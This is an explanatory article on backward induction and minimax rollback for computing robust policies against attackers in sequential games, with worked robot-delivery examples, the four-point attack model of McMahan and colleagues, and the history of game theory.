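# Backward induction and minimax rollback for robust defence in sequential adversarial games

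## What is a sequential adversarial game, and what makes a policy robust in it?

A sequential adversarial game is a mathematical model of an agent, called the victim, that acts over several steps while an opponent, called the attacker, interferes at each one. Such models help designers work out how the victim should act when they cannot rule out sabotage. The victim may be a robot or any other system that chooses actions in sequence, and the attacker may be a person or a program. A policy is the victim's complete plan of action. It is robust if it does as well as possible against the most harmful interference available to the attacker. If both sides can see the situation and they take turns moving, the victim can compute a robust policy by backward induction, also called rollback, which solves the last step first and works back to the start.

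### The victim's problem without an attacker

A delivery robot has to cross a building site to reach a loading bay. The *state*, s, is everything about the current situation that affects what can happen next, which here is the cell of the site the robot is in. The *action*, a, is the command the robot sends to its motors, such as forward, left or wait. Because the ground is slippery, the same command can have different results. The *transition probability* P(s′ | s, a) is the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. For example, on wet clay "forward" moves the robot one cell with probability 0.9 and leaves it where it was with probability 0.1.

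The *reward* r(s, a) is the number the designers assign to a step, averaged over the places where the step might end. They might give 1 for each step that ends in the bay and −20 for a fall into a trench. Each step of the game is a *stage*, and the *horizon* H is the number of stages in the game. Designers who prefer early rewards to late ones multiply a reward that arrives k stages from now by γᵏ, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. A game with a fixed end doesn't need discounting, which is equivalent to setting γ = 1. In a game that never ends, a γ below 1 keeps the total reward finite.

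A *policy* π gives an action for every state and every stage. The stage matters because time is limited. For example, a robot with two stages left gains nothing by starting a ten-cell detour. Bellman argued in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954) that someone who makes decisions in stages needs only a rule for what to do in the current state, not a full list of future decisions in advance.

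The *value* of a policy is the expected total reward from following it:

V(π) = E[ r(s₁, a₁) + γ·r(s₂, a₂) + … + γ^(H−1)·r(s_H, a_H) ]

where E stands for the average over everything that chance may do. Suppose that the bay lies one cell ahead over wet clay, that three stages remain, and that the policy is to send "forward" until the robot is in the bay and "wait" after that. The robot is in the bay at the end of the first stage with probability 0.9, at the end of the second with probability 0.99 and at the end of the third with probability 0.999. The value is the sum, 2.889, or about 2.60 with a discount factor of 0.9. The same kind of sum, taken from some later state to the end of the game, is the *continuation value* of that state.

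Mathematicians call this a Markov decision process: one decision-maker, and a next state whose odds depend only on the present state and action.

### What the attacker adds

Suppose someone on the site has a transmitter that can overwrite the robot's commands. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) limits the attacker to a *feasible set* of manipulations, because some are physically impossible and others would risk detection. For an attack on commands, the feasible set B(s, a) contains the commands that the attacker can substitute for a in state s. Where the site's cameras can see the robot, B(s, a) may contain only a, so the attacker cannot change the command there. In the unwatched cell before the bay, with the trench on the left, B(s, forward) might be {forward, left}. The paper also treats attacks on the state itself, on what the victim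 observes and on the reward it receives.

The attacker also has a policy, ν, which picks a change from the feasible set. The victim's value depends on both policies, so we write it as V(π, ν).

Within each stage, the robot issues its command, the attacker sees the command and may alter it, and then the robot moves. The game is therefore *turn-based*, meaning that one side acts at a time and sees the current state when it does. *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* formally defines a turn-based game as one in which each state belongs to one player, who alone chooses there, whereas in a concurrent game both players choose independently in every state. The robot's game fits this definition if "robot about to issue a command" and "attacker holding the command" count as two different states.

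A *best response* is the reply that gives a player the most, given what the other side does. Once the robot's policy is fixed, the attacker can treat the robot's behaviour as part of the environment. Neyman states in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games* that a player whose opponents all follow fixed rules that depend only on the current state faces an ordinary Markov decision process. (If the rules also depend on the stage, one can add the stage to the state.) An attacker who knows the robot's policy can therefore find a best response by solving a standard planning problem.

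The meaning of "the most" depends on the attacker's aims. McMahan and colleagues give the attacker its own reward function g. If g = −r, the attacker's gain is exactly the victim's loss and the game is *zero-sum*, as with a vandal who only wants the delivery to fail. If the attacker has aims of its own, the game is *general-sum*. For example, a thief who wants the robot to turn up at the side gate gains when it takes the prescribed turns, and may not care what the owner loses.

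The robot is again in the cell before the bay, with three stages left and a vandal at the transmitter. The direct route was worth 2.889 on an empty site. Under attack, "forward" becomes "left", the robot drops into the trench, and the game ends with a value of −20. Waiting in place earns 0. We also assume a detour over dry, fenced concrete, where the attacker can change nothing. It reaches the bay in the third stage and earns 1. The best policy on an empty site is therefore the worst of the three when the vandal is there, and the robot should take the detour.

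### Why preparing for a known attack is not enough

The designers might instead tune the policy to the attacks they have seen. This can go wrong in a game where the robot chooses once between two roads and the attacker can jam one of them. The game is zero-sum, and the numbers are the robot's reward.

| | Attacker jams north | Attacker jams south |
|---|---|---|
| Robot takes north road | 2 | 8 |
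| Robot takes south road | 6 | 4 |

Suppose every recorded attack was a jam on the south road. A robot tuned to the record takes the north road and expects 8. An attacker who notices this jams the north road, and the robot gets 2, the lowest number in the table. The recorded attacks may also be meant to mislead. As McMahan and colleagues point out, an attacker can lie about its method so that the victim picks a policy that suits the attacker. Even if past attackers were honest, the next one may use a different method. The designers would have to patch the policy after every new attack and would still be exposed to the next, which McMahan and colleagues call a "cat-and-mouse game". They write that nearly all earlier defences addressed one specific, known attack.

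Their remedy is to ask for the policy whose worst case is best. For each policy π, find the feasible attack that hurts it most and note the value that remains; then choose the policy for which this remainder is largest. In symbols the victim wants

max over π of ( min over ν of V(π, ν) ).

The result is the *minimax value*, the largest expected reward that the victim can guarantee whatever the attacker does. In the table, it is 4 when the attacker sees the robot's choice, because the robot can guarantee 4 by taking the south road but only 2 by taking the north road. In the cell before the bay, it is 1.

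McMahan and colleagues instead take the inner minimum over the attacker's best responses to π. If several are equally good for the attacker, the victim assumes it will face the most harmful one. In a zero-sum game, the attacker's best responses are the attacks that harm the victim most, so the two formulas agree. They can differ when the attacker has other aims.

A small experiment in the same paper shows how much an attacker can lower a policy's score over many stages. The victim has 20 stages to cross a 10-by-10 grid between opposite corners. It earns 1 on entering the goal cell and 1 for each further stage there, and loses 20 each time it enters a lava cell. The shortest path takes 18 moves, so the best possible total is 3, which the ordinary optimal policy achieves without an attack. The attacker can act only in two unmonitored regions, near the other two corners. The same policy scored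 −100 when the attacker falsified what the victim saw, 0 when it physically moved the victim, and −160 when it replaced the victim's actions. The victim never reached the goal in these runs. The robust policy passes between the two regions and scores 3 even under the strongest attack.

Safety required no extra steps in the grid because one of the shortest paths happened to be safe. The robot by the trench, however, gives up 1.889 for safety on every day when no vandal comes. The victim in the grid also knew where the attacker could act. A max-min policy protects against every attack in the feasible set but does not guarantee protection against attacks outside it, so if designers make the set too small, the guarantee does not cover the opponent they actually face. Making the set very large is also a problem, because, as McMahan and colleagues concede, even an optimal defence may be of little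 use against an attacker with too much power. They urge better detection to limit what the attacker can do.

### Why the order of moves matters

In the max-min formula, the victim chooses first and the attacker replies. The table of roads shows that this order affects the reward. If the robot picks its road first and the attacker sees the choice, the robot picks south and earns 4. Suppose instead that the attacker places the jammer first and the robot sees where it is. The robot can then earn 6 by going south if the north road is jammed, or 8 by going north if the south road is jammed, so the attacker jams the north road and the robot earns 6. The table of rewards is the same in both games, and the robot earns 2 more in the second only because it sees the attacker's move before choosing its own.

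In a zero-sum game, the side that moves second can guarantee at least as much as it could by moving first, because it can ignore what it has seen and play whatever it would have played first.

If neither side sees the other's move, the robot can do better by choosing its road at random. If it takes the north road with probability 1/4, it earns an average of ¼·2 + ¾·6 = 5 when the north road is jammed and ¼·8 + ¾·4 = 5 when the south road is jammed. The attacker can keep the robot's average from exceeding 5 by jamming each road half the time. Randomizing doesn't help against an attacker that sees which road the robot has taken. That attacker jams the road in use, so the robot earns 2 on the north road or 4 on the south road, and no choice of probabilities raises its average above 4.

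An attacker that tampers with commands has this stronger position because the robot must send a command before anyone can alter it. The robot should therefore plan as the first mover, and it gains nothing by randomising.

### Where the ideas come from

In 1913 Ernst Zermelo asked whether the value of a chess position can be defined without appeal to a "perfect player", and how many moves a player in a winning position needs to force the win. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, translated the paper and found no backward induction in it, although textbooks often credit Zermelo with the method. Zermelo argued instead that a player who can win need not let a position recur. The first proof by backward induction that they could find is in the 1944 book by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Von Neumann had already asked in 1928 how a player should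 behave to achieve a good result, and that paper, according to *Decision-Making in Repeated Games*, contained the first proof of the minimax theorem. The theorem says that a finite two-player zero-sum game has the same value whichever player moves first, provided both may randomise and neither sees the outcome of the other's randomisation; the 5 in the example is such a value. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, added a state that changes with the players' choices. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call this the first general dynamic model of a game. In the same years Bellman was building dynamic programming, the theory of decisions in stages, on the principle that after any first decision the remaining ones must be optimal for the state that results. Most of Bellman's examples have a single decision-maker, but the last is a "game of survival" in which two gamblers try to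 ruin each other, and its equation has both a maximum and a minimum where the others have only a maximum. Reinhard Selten came to the subject by studying competition between firms. As Selten recalls in *Reinhard Selten*, an autobiographical note, a model of a market with sluggish demand had one natural equilibrium and many others, and the definition of subgame perfectness, published in 1965, was meant to distinguish the natural one.

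Two policies form an *equilibrium* if each is a best response to the other. A *subgame* is what remains of the game from some point onward. Selten (1994), in *Multistage Game Models and Delay Supergames*, calls an equilibrium *subgame-perfect* if the policies also form an equilibrium in every subgame. Mäler explained in the *Award ceremony speech* for Selten's Nobel Prize that this extra condition excludes equilibria that rest on empty threats, which a player would have no interest in carrying out. If the robot lands in a cell off its planned route, its policy from there on must still be a best response to the attacker's.

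## How is an attack on an acting agent written as a turn-based game?

The attack on the robot's commands is already a turn-based game, but an attacker might also tow the robot away, feed false pictures to its camera or tamper with its score. McMahan and colleagues fit all of these attacks into one model by splitting each stage into smaller moves, one for each piece of information that passes between the victim and its environment. The attacker can interfere with each piece as it passes.

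### Four points of attack within one stage

In a stage without an attacker, the environment enters a state s, and the victim receives an observation o, such as a camera image, whose probability depends on s. The victim sends an action a, and the environment returns a reward r and moves to its next state. An attacker can target the state, the observation, the action or the reward.

| Kind of attack | Example on the building site | What the change affects |
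|---|---|---|
| State attack | Someone tows the robot to another cell | The observation, the reward and the next state |
| Observation attack | A false image reaches the robot's camera | The action the robot chooses |
| Action attack | A transmitter replaces "forward" with "left" | The reward and the next state |
| Reward attack | Someone edits the delivery log | The reward the robot receives |

State attacks and observation attacks are easy to confuse. After a tow, the robot really is in another cell, and its camera shows that cell correctly. After a false image, the robot is where it was but acts as if it were elsewhere. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on agents that learn with neural networks, counts both as attacks on the state. It reports that most published attacks target the state in this broad sense and that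 fewer target actions or rewards. It also covers attacks that alter the victim's own network, which fit none of the four kinds in the table because the attacker in McMahan and colleagues' model can change what passes to and from the victim but not the victim's policy.

The feasible set can depend on everything that has happened so far in the stage. For example, the attacker may be limited to forged images that resemble the true one. The feasible sets are B(s) for state attacks, B(s, o) for observation attacks, B(s, o, a) for action attacks and B(s, o, a, r) for reward attacks. If the robot always sees its true cell, o adds nothing to s, and the set for action attacks is the B(s, a) of the trench example. Designers can rule out one kind of attack by leaving only the true item in the feasible set for that attack.

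### Adding earlier exchanges to the state

In the middle of a stage, the robot's cell no longer tells the attacker everything that affects what can happen next. In the cell before the bay, the transmitter can turn "forward" into "left" but can do nothing to "wait", so the attacker's options depend on the command as well as the cell. McMahan and colleagues therefore add to the state whatever has already passed in the current stage. The attacker's moves then look like this, with † marking an item after the attacker has dealt with it:

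1. In state s, the attacker picks s†. The environment produces an observation o with probability O(o | s†), and the enlarged state becomes (s†, o).
2. In state (s, o), the attacker picks o†. The victim chooses action a with probability π(a | o†), and the enlarged state becomes (s, o†, a).
3. In state (s, o, a), the attacker picks a†. The environment produces a reward r with probability R(r | s, a†), and the enlarged state becomes (s, o, a†, r).
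4. In state (s, o, a, r), the attacker picks r† and collects its own reward g(s, a, r†). The environment moves to s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the next stage begins.

The altered item replaces the original in the record, because the environment responds to the altered one. After a tow, for example, s is the cell where the robot now stands. The attacker can discard the record at the end of each stage, so it never has to remember more than four items. If the victim's policy relies on memory of earlier stages, the enlarged state must also include that memory.

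With the extra moves, each stage takes four moves, so applying a discount factor of γ = 0.9 at every move would multiply a reward one stage later by 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, instead of the intended 0.9. McMahan and colleagues therefore discount each move by the fourth root, γ^(1/4), which is about 0.974 here, so that four moves multiply to γ. The reward comes at the fourth move, after three discounts, so every total is multiplied by γ^(3/4). This does not change which attack is best. If γ = 1, no adjustment is needed.

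### The attacker's problem when the victim's policy is fixed

If the victim's policy π is fixed, the second move above is a random event with known probabilities. The attacker's planning problem is then an ordinary Markov decision process on the enlarged states, which McMahan and colleagues call a meta-MDP. They prove that an optimal policy for the meta-MDP is also an optimal attack on π. They also show that the attacker needs no randomness or memory of earlier stages, so an optimal attack can specify one change for each enlarged state.

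Standard planning methods find such an attack in polynomial time, so the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The proof requires either that only finitely many rewards are possible or that the attacker cannot alter the rewards, since otherwise there would be infinitely many enlarged states. An attacker who knows neither the environment nor the policy can learn an optimal attack by trial and error in a polynomial number of trials.

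A site with 100 cells and five commands, the size of the grid in McMahan and colleagues' experiment, has 600 enlarged states if only action attacks are allowed. The robot then sees its true cell and rewards need not be recorded, so the count includes only the 100 states in which the robot is about to send a command and the 100 × 5 = 500 pairs of a cell and a command. With all four kinds of attack, 100 possible observations and three possible rewards, there are 100 + 10,000 + 50,000 + 150,000 = 210,100 enlarged states. This count is much larger, but it still comes from multiplying the sizes of the parts and does not grow exponentially with the number of cells.

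Splitting the stage also keeps the mathematics simple, because each move involves only one of the probabilities O, π, R and P. A model that went from one cell to the next in a single move would have to multiply π by P. McMahan and colleagues use this to show that if the environment and the victim's policy are both linear, meaning their probabilities are weighted sums of known features, the attacker's problem is linear too. Methods for large linear problems can then solve it.

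*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same reduction for an attacker that changes a robot's commands by a limited amount. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) applies it to a simplified self-driving car, in an example that shows why the attacker has to plan ahead. The car switches between modes such as lane keeping, decelerating, parking and stopped, and the attacker wants it to stop as soon as possible. An attempt to force an action succeeds with a known probability, and if it fails the car does what it would have done anyway. From lane keeping, the attacker can steer the car towards a stop through either decelerating or parking. If everything else is equal, the better route depends on how easily the attacker can force the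 final step from each of those modes. Suppose the car relies on engine telemetry while decelerating and on GPS while parking. The best attack during lane keeping then depends on which of those two sensors is easier to attack, even if the car uses neither in that mode.

Choi and colleagues leave defence to future work. A designer can test a policy by solving the attacker's problem, which gives the worst that can happen to that policy, but the solution does not identify which policy to choose.

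### Letting the victim choose its action

To find a good policy for the victim, McMahan and colleagues turn the victim's action from a chance event into a choice. They add an enlarged state, (s, o†, ∅), where ∅ marks the empty place for the action. In this state the victim may pick any action a, which leads with certainty to (s, o†, a). A stage now has five moves: the attacker moves on the state and then the observation, the victim acts, and the attacker moves on the action and then the reward. The discount factor for each move is therefore the fifth root of γ, about 0.979 for γ = 0.9.

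If only action attacks are possible, the 600 enlarged states are enough for the game too. The robot moves in the 100 states that contain only a cell, and the attacker moves in the 500 that also contain a command. This smaller game has two moves per stage, so the discount factor for each move can be the square root of γ. Any pair of robot and attacker policies earns the same return in the game as on the site, up to a constant factor from discounting, so the robot's best policy in the game is also its best policy on the site.

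The game is fully turn-based only if the victim sees the true state when it moves. This holds when the environment is fully observable and the attacker cannot falsify observations. Under an observation attack, the victim in (s, o†, ∅) sees o† instead of s, which makes the best policy much harder to find.

### Why the victim gains nothing by randomising

As in the example of the two roads, randomising does not help against an attacker that sees the choice before it moves. An attacker that tampers with commands sees the choice at every stage, because it moves in (s, o, a), which contains the command sent and not just the probabilities it was drawn from.

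Suppose that the attacker is fully opposed to the victim and that only action attacks are possible. For each action a, let m(a) be what the victim can expect from here to the end if it sends a and the attacker makes the most harmful change:

m(a) = min over a† in B(s, a) of [ r(s, a†) + γ · (expected continuation value after a†) ]

If the victim sends each action a with probability p(a), its expected value is the average of the m(a) weighted by these probabilities. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so the victim does at least as well by always sending the action with the largest m(a). In the cell before the bay, m is −20 for "forward", 0 for "wait" and 1 for the first step of the detour. Choosing between "forward" and the detour with equal probability gives −9.5 on average, while always taking the detour gives 1.

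Randomising can help if the attacker must choose its action before it sees the command. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, consider an attacker that chooses an action ā from the state alone. The robot then carries out (1 − α)·a + α·ā, where a is the commanded action and α measures the attacker's strength. They prove that the best policy may have to be random in this case.

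For example, suppose steering commands run from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), α is 1/2, and the robot has to leave a track on either side, so its reward is the size of the steering it actually carries out. If the robot always sends the same command a, the attacker plays −a and the reward is 0. If the robot tosses a coin between −1 and 1, its average reward is 1/2 whatever the attacker does. An attacker that saw the result of each toss could bring the reward back to 0.

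Tessler and colleagues also study an attacker that replaces the robot's command with probability α and otherwise leaves it alone. Here too, the robot does not need to randomise. Its command and the attacker's are never combined, so for given continuation values its best command is the same whatever the attacker would do. Designers therefore have to establish both what the attacker can change and what it sees before it acts.

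### Which reward counts as the victim's

The victim's reward in this game is r†, the reward it receives after any tampering. An attacker who changes a delivery log from 1 to 0 therefore lowers the victim's reward by 1, even if the parcel arrived. This makes sense if the reward is the goal itself, such as a payment, but less sense if it only measures something else. Suppose the north gate brings three deliveries but the attacker can reset its counter to 0, while the south gate brings one delivery and has a counter that nobody can tamper with. The robust policy goes south, and the owner gets one delivery instead of three. Designers who know the true reward and care only about it can avoid this problem by making r the only element of B(s, o, a, r).

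That remedy is not available to a victim that has to learn the rewards from tampered data. In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025), an adversary can corrupt each reward the learner sees with a fixed probability below one half, but policies are still judged by their true expected reward. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, also distinguish the rewards the agent sees from the true ones. Their agent doesn't know the true rewards, so it looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance. A guarantee about received reward in McMahan and colleagues' game therefore differs from the guarantees in these two papers, which concern true reward.

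### Attack–defence trees

Security analysts also describe attacks and countermeasures with attack–defence trees, which break a goal into sub-goals. In an example from *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025), a thief who wants a user's data needs both the login credentials and the decryption key, and can get the credentials by phishing or in any of three other ways. Training users blocks phishing, and software updates block two of the other ways unless the thief disables the updates. Kordy, Mauw and colleagues (2010), in *Attack—Defense Trees and Two-Player Binary Zero-Sum Extensive Form Games Are Equivalent*, proved that when all that matters is which side succeeds, such trees are equivalent to zero-sum game trees that end in a win for one side. Where the thief needs several things at once, the defender in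 the game chooses which one to contest, because the thief has them all exactly when the defender cannot find one that is missing. These trees contain no chance events and no rewards that add up over time, so they cannot describe a robot that slips on wet clay and collects a score. *Quantitative verification and synthesis of attack-defence scenarios* comes closer to McMahan and colleagues' model by adding the order of actions and translating the trees into two-player stochastic games. Copae and colleagues give both sides costs and work from the leaves to the root to find how expensive the defender can make an attack for each defence budget.

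## How does rollback compute the victim's policy, step by step?

Rollback starts at the last stage, where only the immediate reward matters. For each state, the victim finds the best reward it can guarantee. These guaranteed rewards are the continuation values for the previous stage, which the victim solves in the same way, and so on back to the first stage.

### The recursion for action attacks

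Suppose that the attacker can only replace commands, sees each command before it acts, and wants nothing except the victim's loss. Let Vₕ(s) be the largest expected total that the victim can guarantee from stage h to the end when it is in state s and about to send a command. Then

Vₕ(s) = max over a of ( min over b in B(s, a) of qₕ(s, b) ),

where

qₕ(s, b) = r(s, b) + Σ P(s′ | s, b) · Vₕ₊₁(s′).

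Here a is the command the victim sends, b is the command that reaches the motors, and the sum runs over every possible next state s′. Nothing follows stage H, so the values Vₕ₊₁ are all zero when h = H. Designers who discount later rewards multiply the sum by γ.

The number qₕ(s, b) is what the victim can expect if b takes effect now and both sides play their best from the next stage on. The minimum is the attacker's reply to the command a, and it sits inside the maximum because the attacker moves second. McMahan and colleagues describe the victim at stage h as already committed to its policy for every later stage. Only one command and one reply are then still open, and the victim can settle both by comparing known numbers:

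1. Set the value of every state after stage H to zero, and begin with h = H.
2. For each state s and each command b that could take effect there, compute qₕ(s, b).
3. For each command a that the victim could send in s, find the smallest qₕ(s, b) among the b in B(s, a). Record that b as the attacker's reply to a.
4. Choose the command a whose smallest number is largest. Record a as the victim's action at stage h in state s, and the number as Vₕ(s).
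5. Once every state at stage h has its entry, lower h by one and return to step 2. Stop after h = 1.

Rollback gives the victim's action at every state and stage, the value the victim can guarantee from there, and the adversary's most harmful reply to each command the victim might send.

The calculation is older than the literature on attacks. Grand-Clément's lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), describe a planner who does not know the exact transition probabilities and prepares for the worst ones in a given set. The notes model this as a turn-based game in which the planner moves in state s and an imaginary adversary moves at the pair (s, a). That adversary picks the probabilities of the next state directly, whereas the attacker here picks a command that determines them. According to Grand-Clément, Satia and Lave noted the link with stochastic games in 1973, in the first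 paper on such planning problems.

Step 3 takes a separate minimum for each state and command. As the notes point out, this is valid only if the attacker's choice for one state and command doesn't restrict its choices for the others. An attacker that can strike only once in the whole game violates this condition.

### A worked example

A robot has two stages to make a delivery. In the first, it sends the command "short" or "long", which takes it to a place called Bridge or Road and earns no reward. In the second, it sends one more command and collects its reward.

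| State | Command sent | Result if the attacker leaves it alone | Result if the attacker changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | short | Bridge | No change possible |
| Start | long | Road with probability 0.8, Bridge with 0.2 | A detour: Road with probability 0.5, Bridge with 0.5 |
| Bridge | go | 10 | −20 |
| Bridge | back | 2 | No change possible |
| Road | run | 8 | 0 |
| Road | walk | 6 | 5 |

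Rollback begins with the second stage. At Bridge, the attacker would make "go" earn −20, while "back" earns 2 whatever the attacker does. The larger of these is 2, so V₂(Bridge) = 2 and the robot should go back. At Road, the attacker would cut the payoff of "run" to 0 and that of "walk" to 5, so V₂(Road) = 5 and the robot should walk.

At the start, "short" leads to Bridge for certain and is worth 2. "Long" has two possible outcomes:

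- If the attacker leaves it alone, it is worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4.
- If the attacker turns it into the detour, it is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5.

The attacker picks the detour, so "long" is worth 3.5. This is more than 2, so V₁(Start) = 3.5. The robust policy is to send "long", then "walk" if the robot arrives at Road or "back" if it arrives at Bridge.

A planner who ignored attacks would also work backwards, but would value Bridge at 10 and Road at 8. "Short" would then be worth 10 and "long" 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 10 = 8.4, so the planner would choose "short" and then "go".

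This game is small enough to check by listing every plan the robot could follow. The last column gives each plan's expected reward when the attacker makes its best reply.

| Plan | Without an attack | Under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| short, then go | 10 | −20 |
| short, then back | 2 | 2 |
| long, then go or run | 8.4 | −10 |
| long, then go or walk | 6.8 | −7.5 |
| long, then back or run | 6.8 | 0.4 |
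| long, then back or walk | 5.2 | 3.5 |

The largest number in the last column is 3.5, which matches the rollback result. The robust plan gives up 4.8 when nobody attacks, but it earns 23.5 more than "short, then go" when somebody does.

The fifth plan shows why the second stage must be solved before anyone can tell which version of "long" harms the robot. If the robot runs at Road, an attack there leaves it with nothing, whereas Bridge still yields 2. The attacker therefore leaves "long" alone and lets the robot reach Road. Against the robust plan, the attacker forces the detour to Bridge, because a robot that walks at Road gets more there than at Bridge.

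The designers also need to account for attacks at the first stage, not only the last. Suppose they used the robust commands at Bridge and Road but chose the first command from the values without attacks, 10 and 8. The robot would take the short way to Bridge and then go back, for a guaranteed reward of 2 instead of 3.5.

### When the attack succeeds only some of the time

The recursion needs only a small change if the attacker cannot always get through. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, take up the setting of Tessler and colleagues in which an adversary takes control with probability ρ and may then choose any action. Their recursion also starts from zero after the last stage and runs from h = H down to 1:

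Vₕ(s) = (1 − ρ) · max over a of qₕ(s, a) + ρ · min over b of qₕ(s, b).

In the delivery game, the attacker's options depend on the robot's command, so the robot must compute the minimum separately for each command before taking the maximum. For each command, it adds (1 − ρ) times the unaltered result and ρ times the worst feasible result, then picks the command with the largest total.

With ρ = 0.2, "go" is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 at Bridge, and "back" is worth 2. At Road, "run" is worth 6.4 and "walk" is worth 5.8. At the start, "long" is worth about 5.78 and "short" is worth 4. The robot still takes the long way, but at the second stage it now takes both risks it avoided before.

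As ρ rises, the robot becomes more cautious. It switches from "short" to "long" once ρ passes 1/11, from "go" to "back" at 4/15, and from "run" to "walk" at 2/7 (about 0.29). Above 2/7, it follows the same policy as against an attacker that always succeeds, so its designers wouldn't need a precise estimate of ρ if they were confident that it was above 0.3.

### Adding attacks on rewards and states

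McMahan and colleagues also give the recursion for an attacker that can replace commands, falsify rewards and move the victim to another state. In the notation used here, with E for an average over chance, it is

Rollback starts at the last step and works backward, using the values for step h + 1 to compute the victim's value in each state s at step h: Vₕ(s) = max over a of min over b in B(s, a) of E[ min over r† in B(s, b, r) of r† + E[ min over s† in B(s′) of Vₕ₊₁(s†) ] ]. The victim chooses action a, which the attacker can replace with any b in B(s, a). The attacker can then replace the resulting reward r with any r† in B(s, b, r), and the next state s′ with any s† in B(s′). The minimums assume the attacker makes the worst choices for the victim, and the expectations average over the random rewards and next states. The victim's policy in state s at step h is to take an action a that achieves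 the maximum.

From left to right, the formula follows the order of moves within a stage: the command a and its replacement b, the reward r and its false version r†, then the next state s′ and the state s† to which the attacker moves the victim. Each minimum comes after the random event that the attacker sees, so the attacker can adapt its reply to the outcome.

The first minimum in the published formula mistakenly defines the feasible set using the altered command instead of the command the victim sent. This would make the attacker's options depend on the option it picked. The correct set is B(s, a), which the paper also uses in its recursion for attackers with other aims.

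A false reward doesn't affect where the victim goes next, so an attacker whose only aim is harm always reports the lowest reward it can. This makes the longer recursion easy to add to the five steps. In the formula for qₕ(s, b), the designers replace r(s, b) with the average of the lowest rewards the attacker could report, and Vₕ₊₁(s′) with the lowest value among the states the attacker could move the victim to from s′.

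If the attacker in the delivery game can also reduce any reward above 2 by 1, "back" still gives 2 at Bridge, but "walk" guarantees only 4 at Road. At the start, the detour is then worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3, so the robot can guarantee 3 instead of 3.5. If the attacker can also tow the robot from Road to Bridge, arriving at Road is worth only 2, the same as arriving at Bridge, and the robot's first command no longer matters.

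The formula places each state attack at the end of a stage. If the attacker can also move the victim before its first command, the formula needs one more minimum at the front, over the victim's possible starting states.

### The grid experiment

McMahan and colleagues tested this kind of calculation on a grid world with 100 cells and 20 stages, so the victim's table has 2,000 entries, each of which is one of four moves or "stay". The ordinary policy's score fell from 3 to −100 under false observations, 0 under state attacks and −160 under action attacks, while the robust policy's score stayed at 3.

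Each entry into lava subtracts 20 points, so −100 means five entries and −160 means eight. In the −100 case, the victim walked into the lava because it was mistaken about where it was. In the −160 case, the attacker steered it there.

Physically moving the victim did the least damage of the attacks, although it looks like the most powerful. McMahan and colleagues explain that the attacker can put the victim into lava, but the victim leaves at once. The score of exactly 0 also implies that being put there did not count as entering. A penalty for each stage spent in lava could have changed the ranking of the attacks.

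The robust policy's path avoided both unmonitored regions where the attacker could act, so the policy did not have to outplay the attacker. Avoiding those regions also kept it safe from false pictures, which the recursion above does not cover.

An empty 10-by-10 grid has 48,620 shortest paths between opposite corners. The lava blocks some of them, but several policies can still tie for the best score when there is no attack. The ordinary calculation does not distinguish between them, and it happened to return a path through one of the unmonitored regions. In this grid, rollback broke the tie in favour of a safe path.

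### What one hand-built grid can show

The experiment shows that a victim that ignores an attacker can do much worse, even when it could protect itself without giving anything up. It also shows that the algorithm finds a safe route where one exists, although a proof already guarantees this for the attacks the recursion covers. The grid is a single hand-coded example, so it doesn't show how often a victim can protect itself without a loss.

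A small change to the map would have lowered the victim's safe score. Every route between the two corners that doesn't pause takes an even number of moves, so the next shortest after 18 takes 20. If the two regions had blocked all the 18-move paths, the victim could have reached the goal safely no earlier than the last stage, and its safe score would have been at most 1. If they had blocked the 20-move paths too, no safe route would have reached the goal in time.

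In the cliff-walking test that Liu and colleagues use, a cautious route is penalised because it is longer. The robot crosses a grid of 4 by 12 cells with a cliff along the bottom edge between start and goal. It loses 1 point for each ordinary move and 100 for a fall, which also sends it back to the start. The shortest route runs along the cliff edge and takes 13 moves, and each row of extra distance from the cliff adds two moves. They trained their robust method with ρ = 0.2 and tested it with disturbed commands. Overall, it scored much higher than a method that ignored disturbances. However, the disturbances were either random commands or a fixed push towards the cliff, and an attacker that planned ahead might have done more harm.

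Worst-case planning can also keep the victim from completing its task at all. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) built a grid with one rewarded goal and several cells that end the game with a reward of −1. The attacker could alter the results of the robot's moves within a rather large feasible set. The worst-case policy avoided the path to the goal. Schott and colleagues call this excessively conservative, but the policy was correct for a feasible set that made the path look too dangerous.

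This grid is also hand-built and was chosen to show the opposite problem. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) reports a larger test of how much caution reduces performance, using 500 separately trained agents on a 5-by-5 grid. It does not test rollback, because the attacker falsifies the agent's position by up to one cell. The cautious agent keeps a list of the cells it might be in and picks the action with the best worst-case outcome across them.

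Without an attacker, the cautious agents scored −687 on average, while agents trained in the ordinary way scored 7.35. In a sample of the cautious agents' runs, about 70 per cent ended only because they reached the limit of 1,000 steps. Venkatesh and colleagues also scored each agent by its worst result against 21 trained attackers and with no attacker. The cautious agents did better on that measure, averaging −744 compared with −969 for the ordinary agents.

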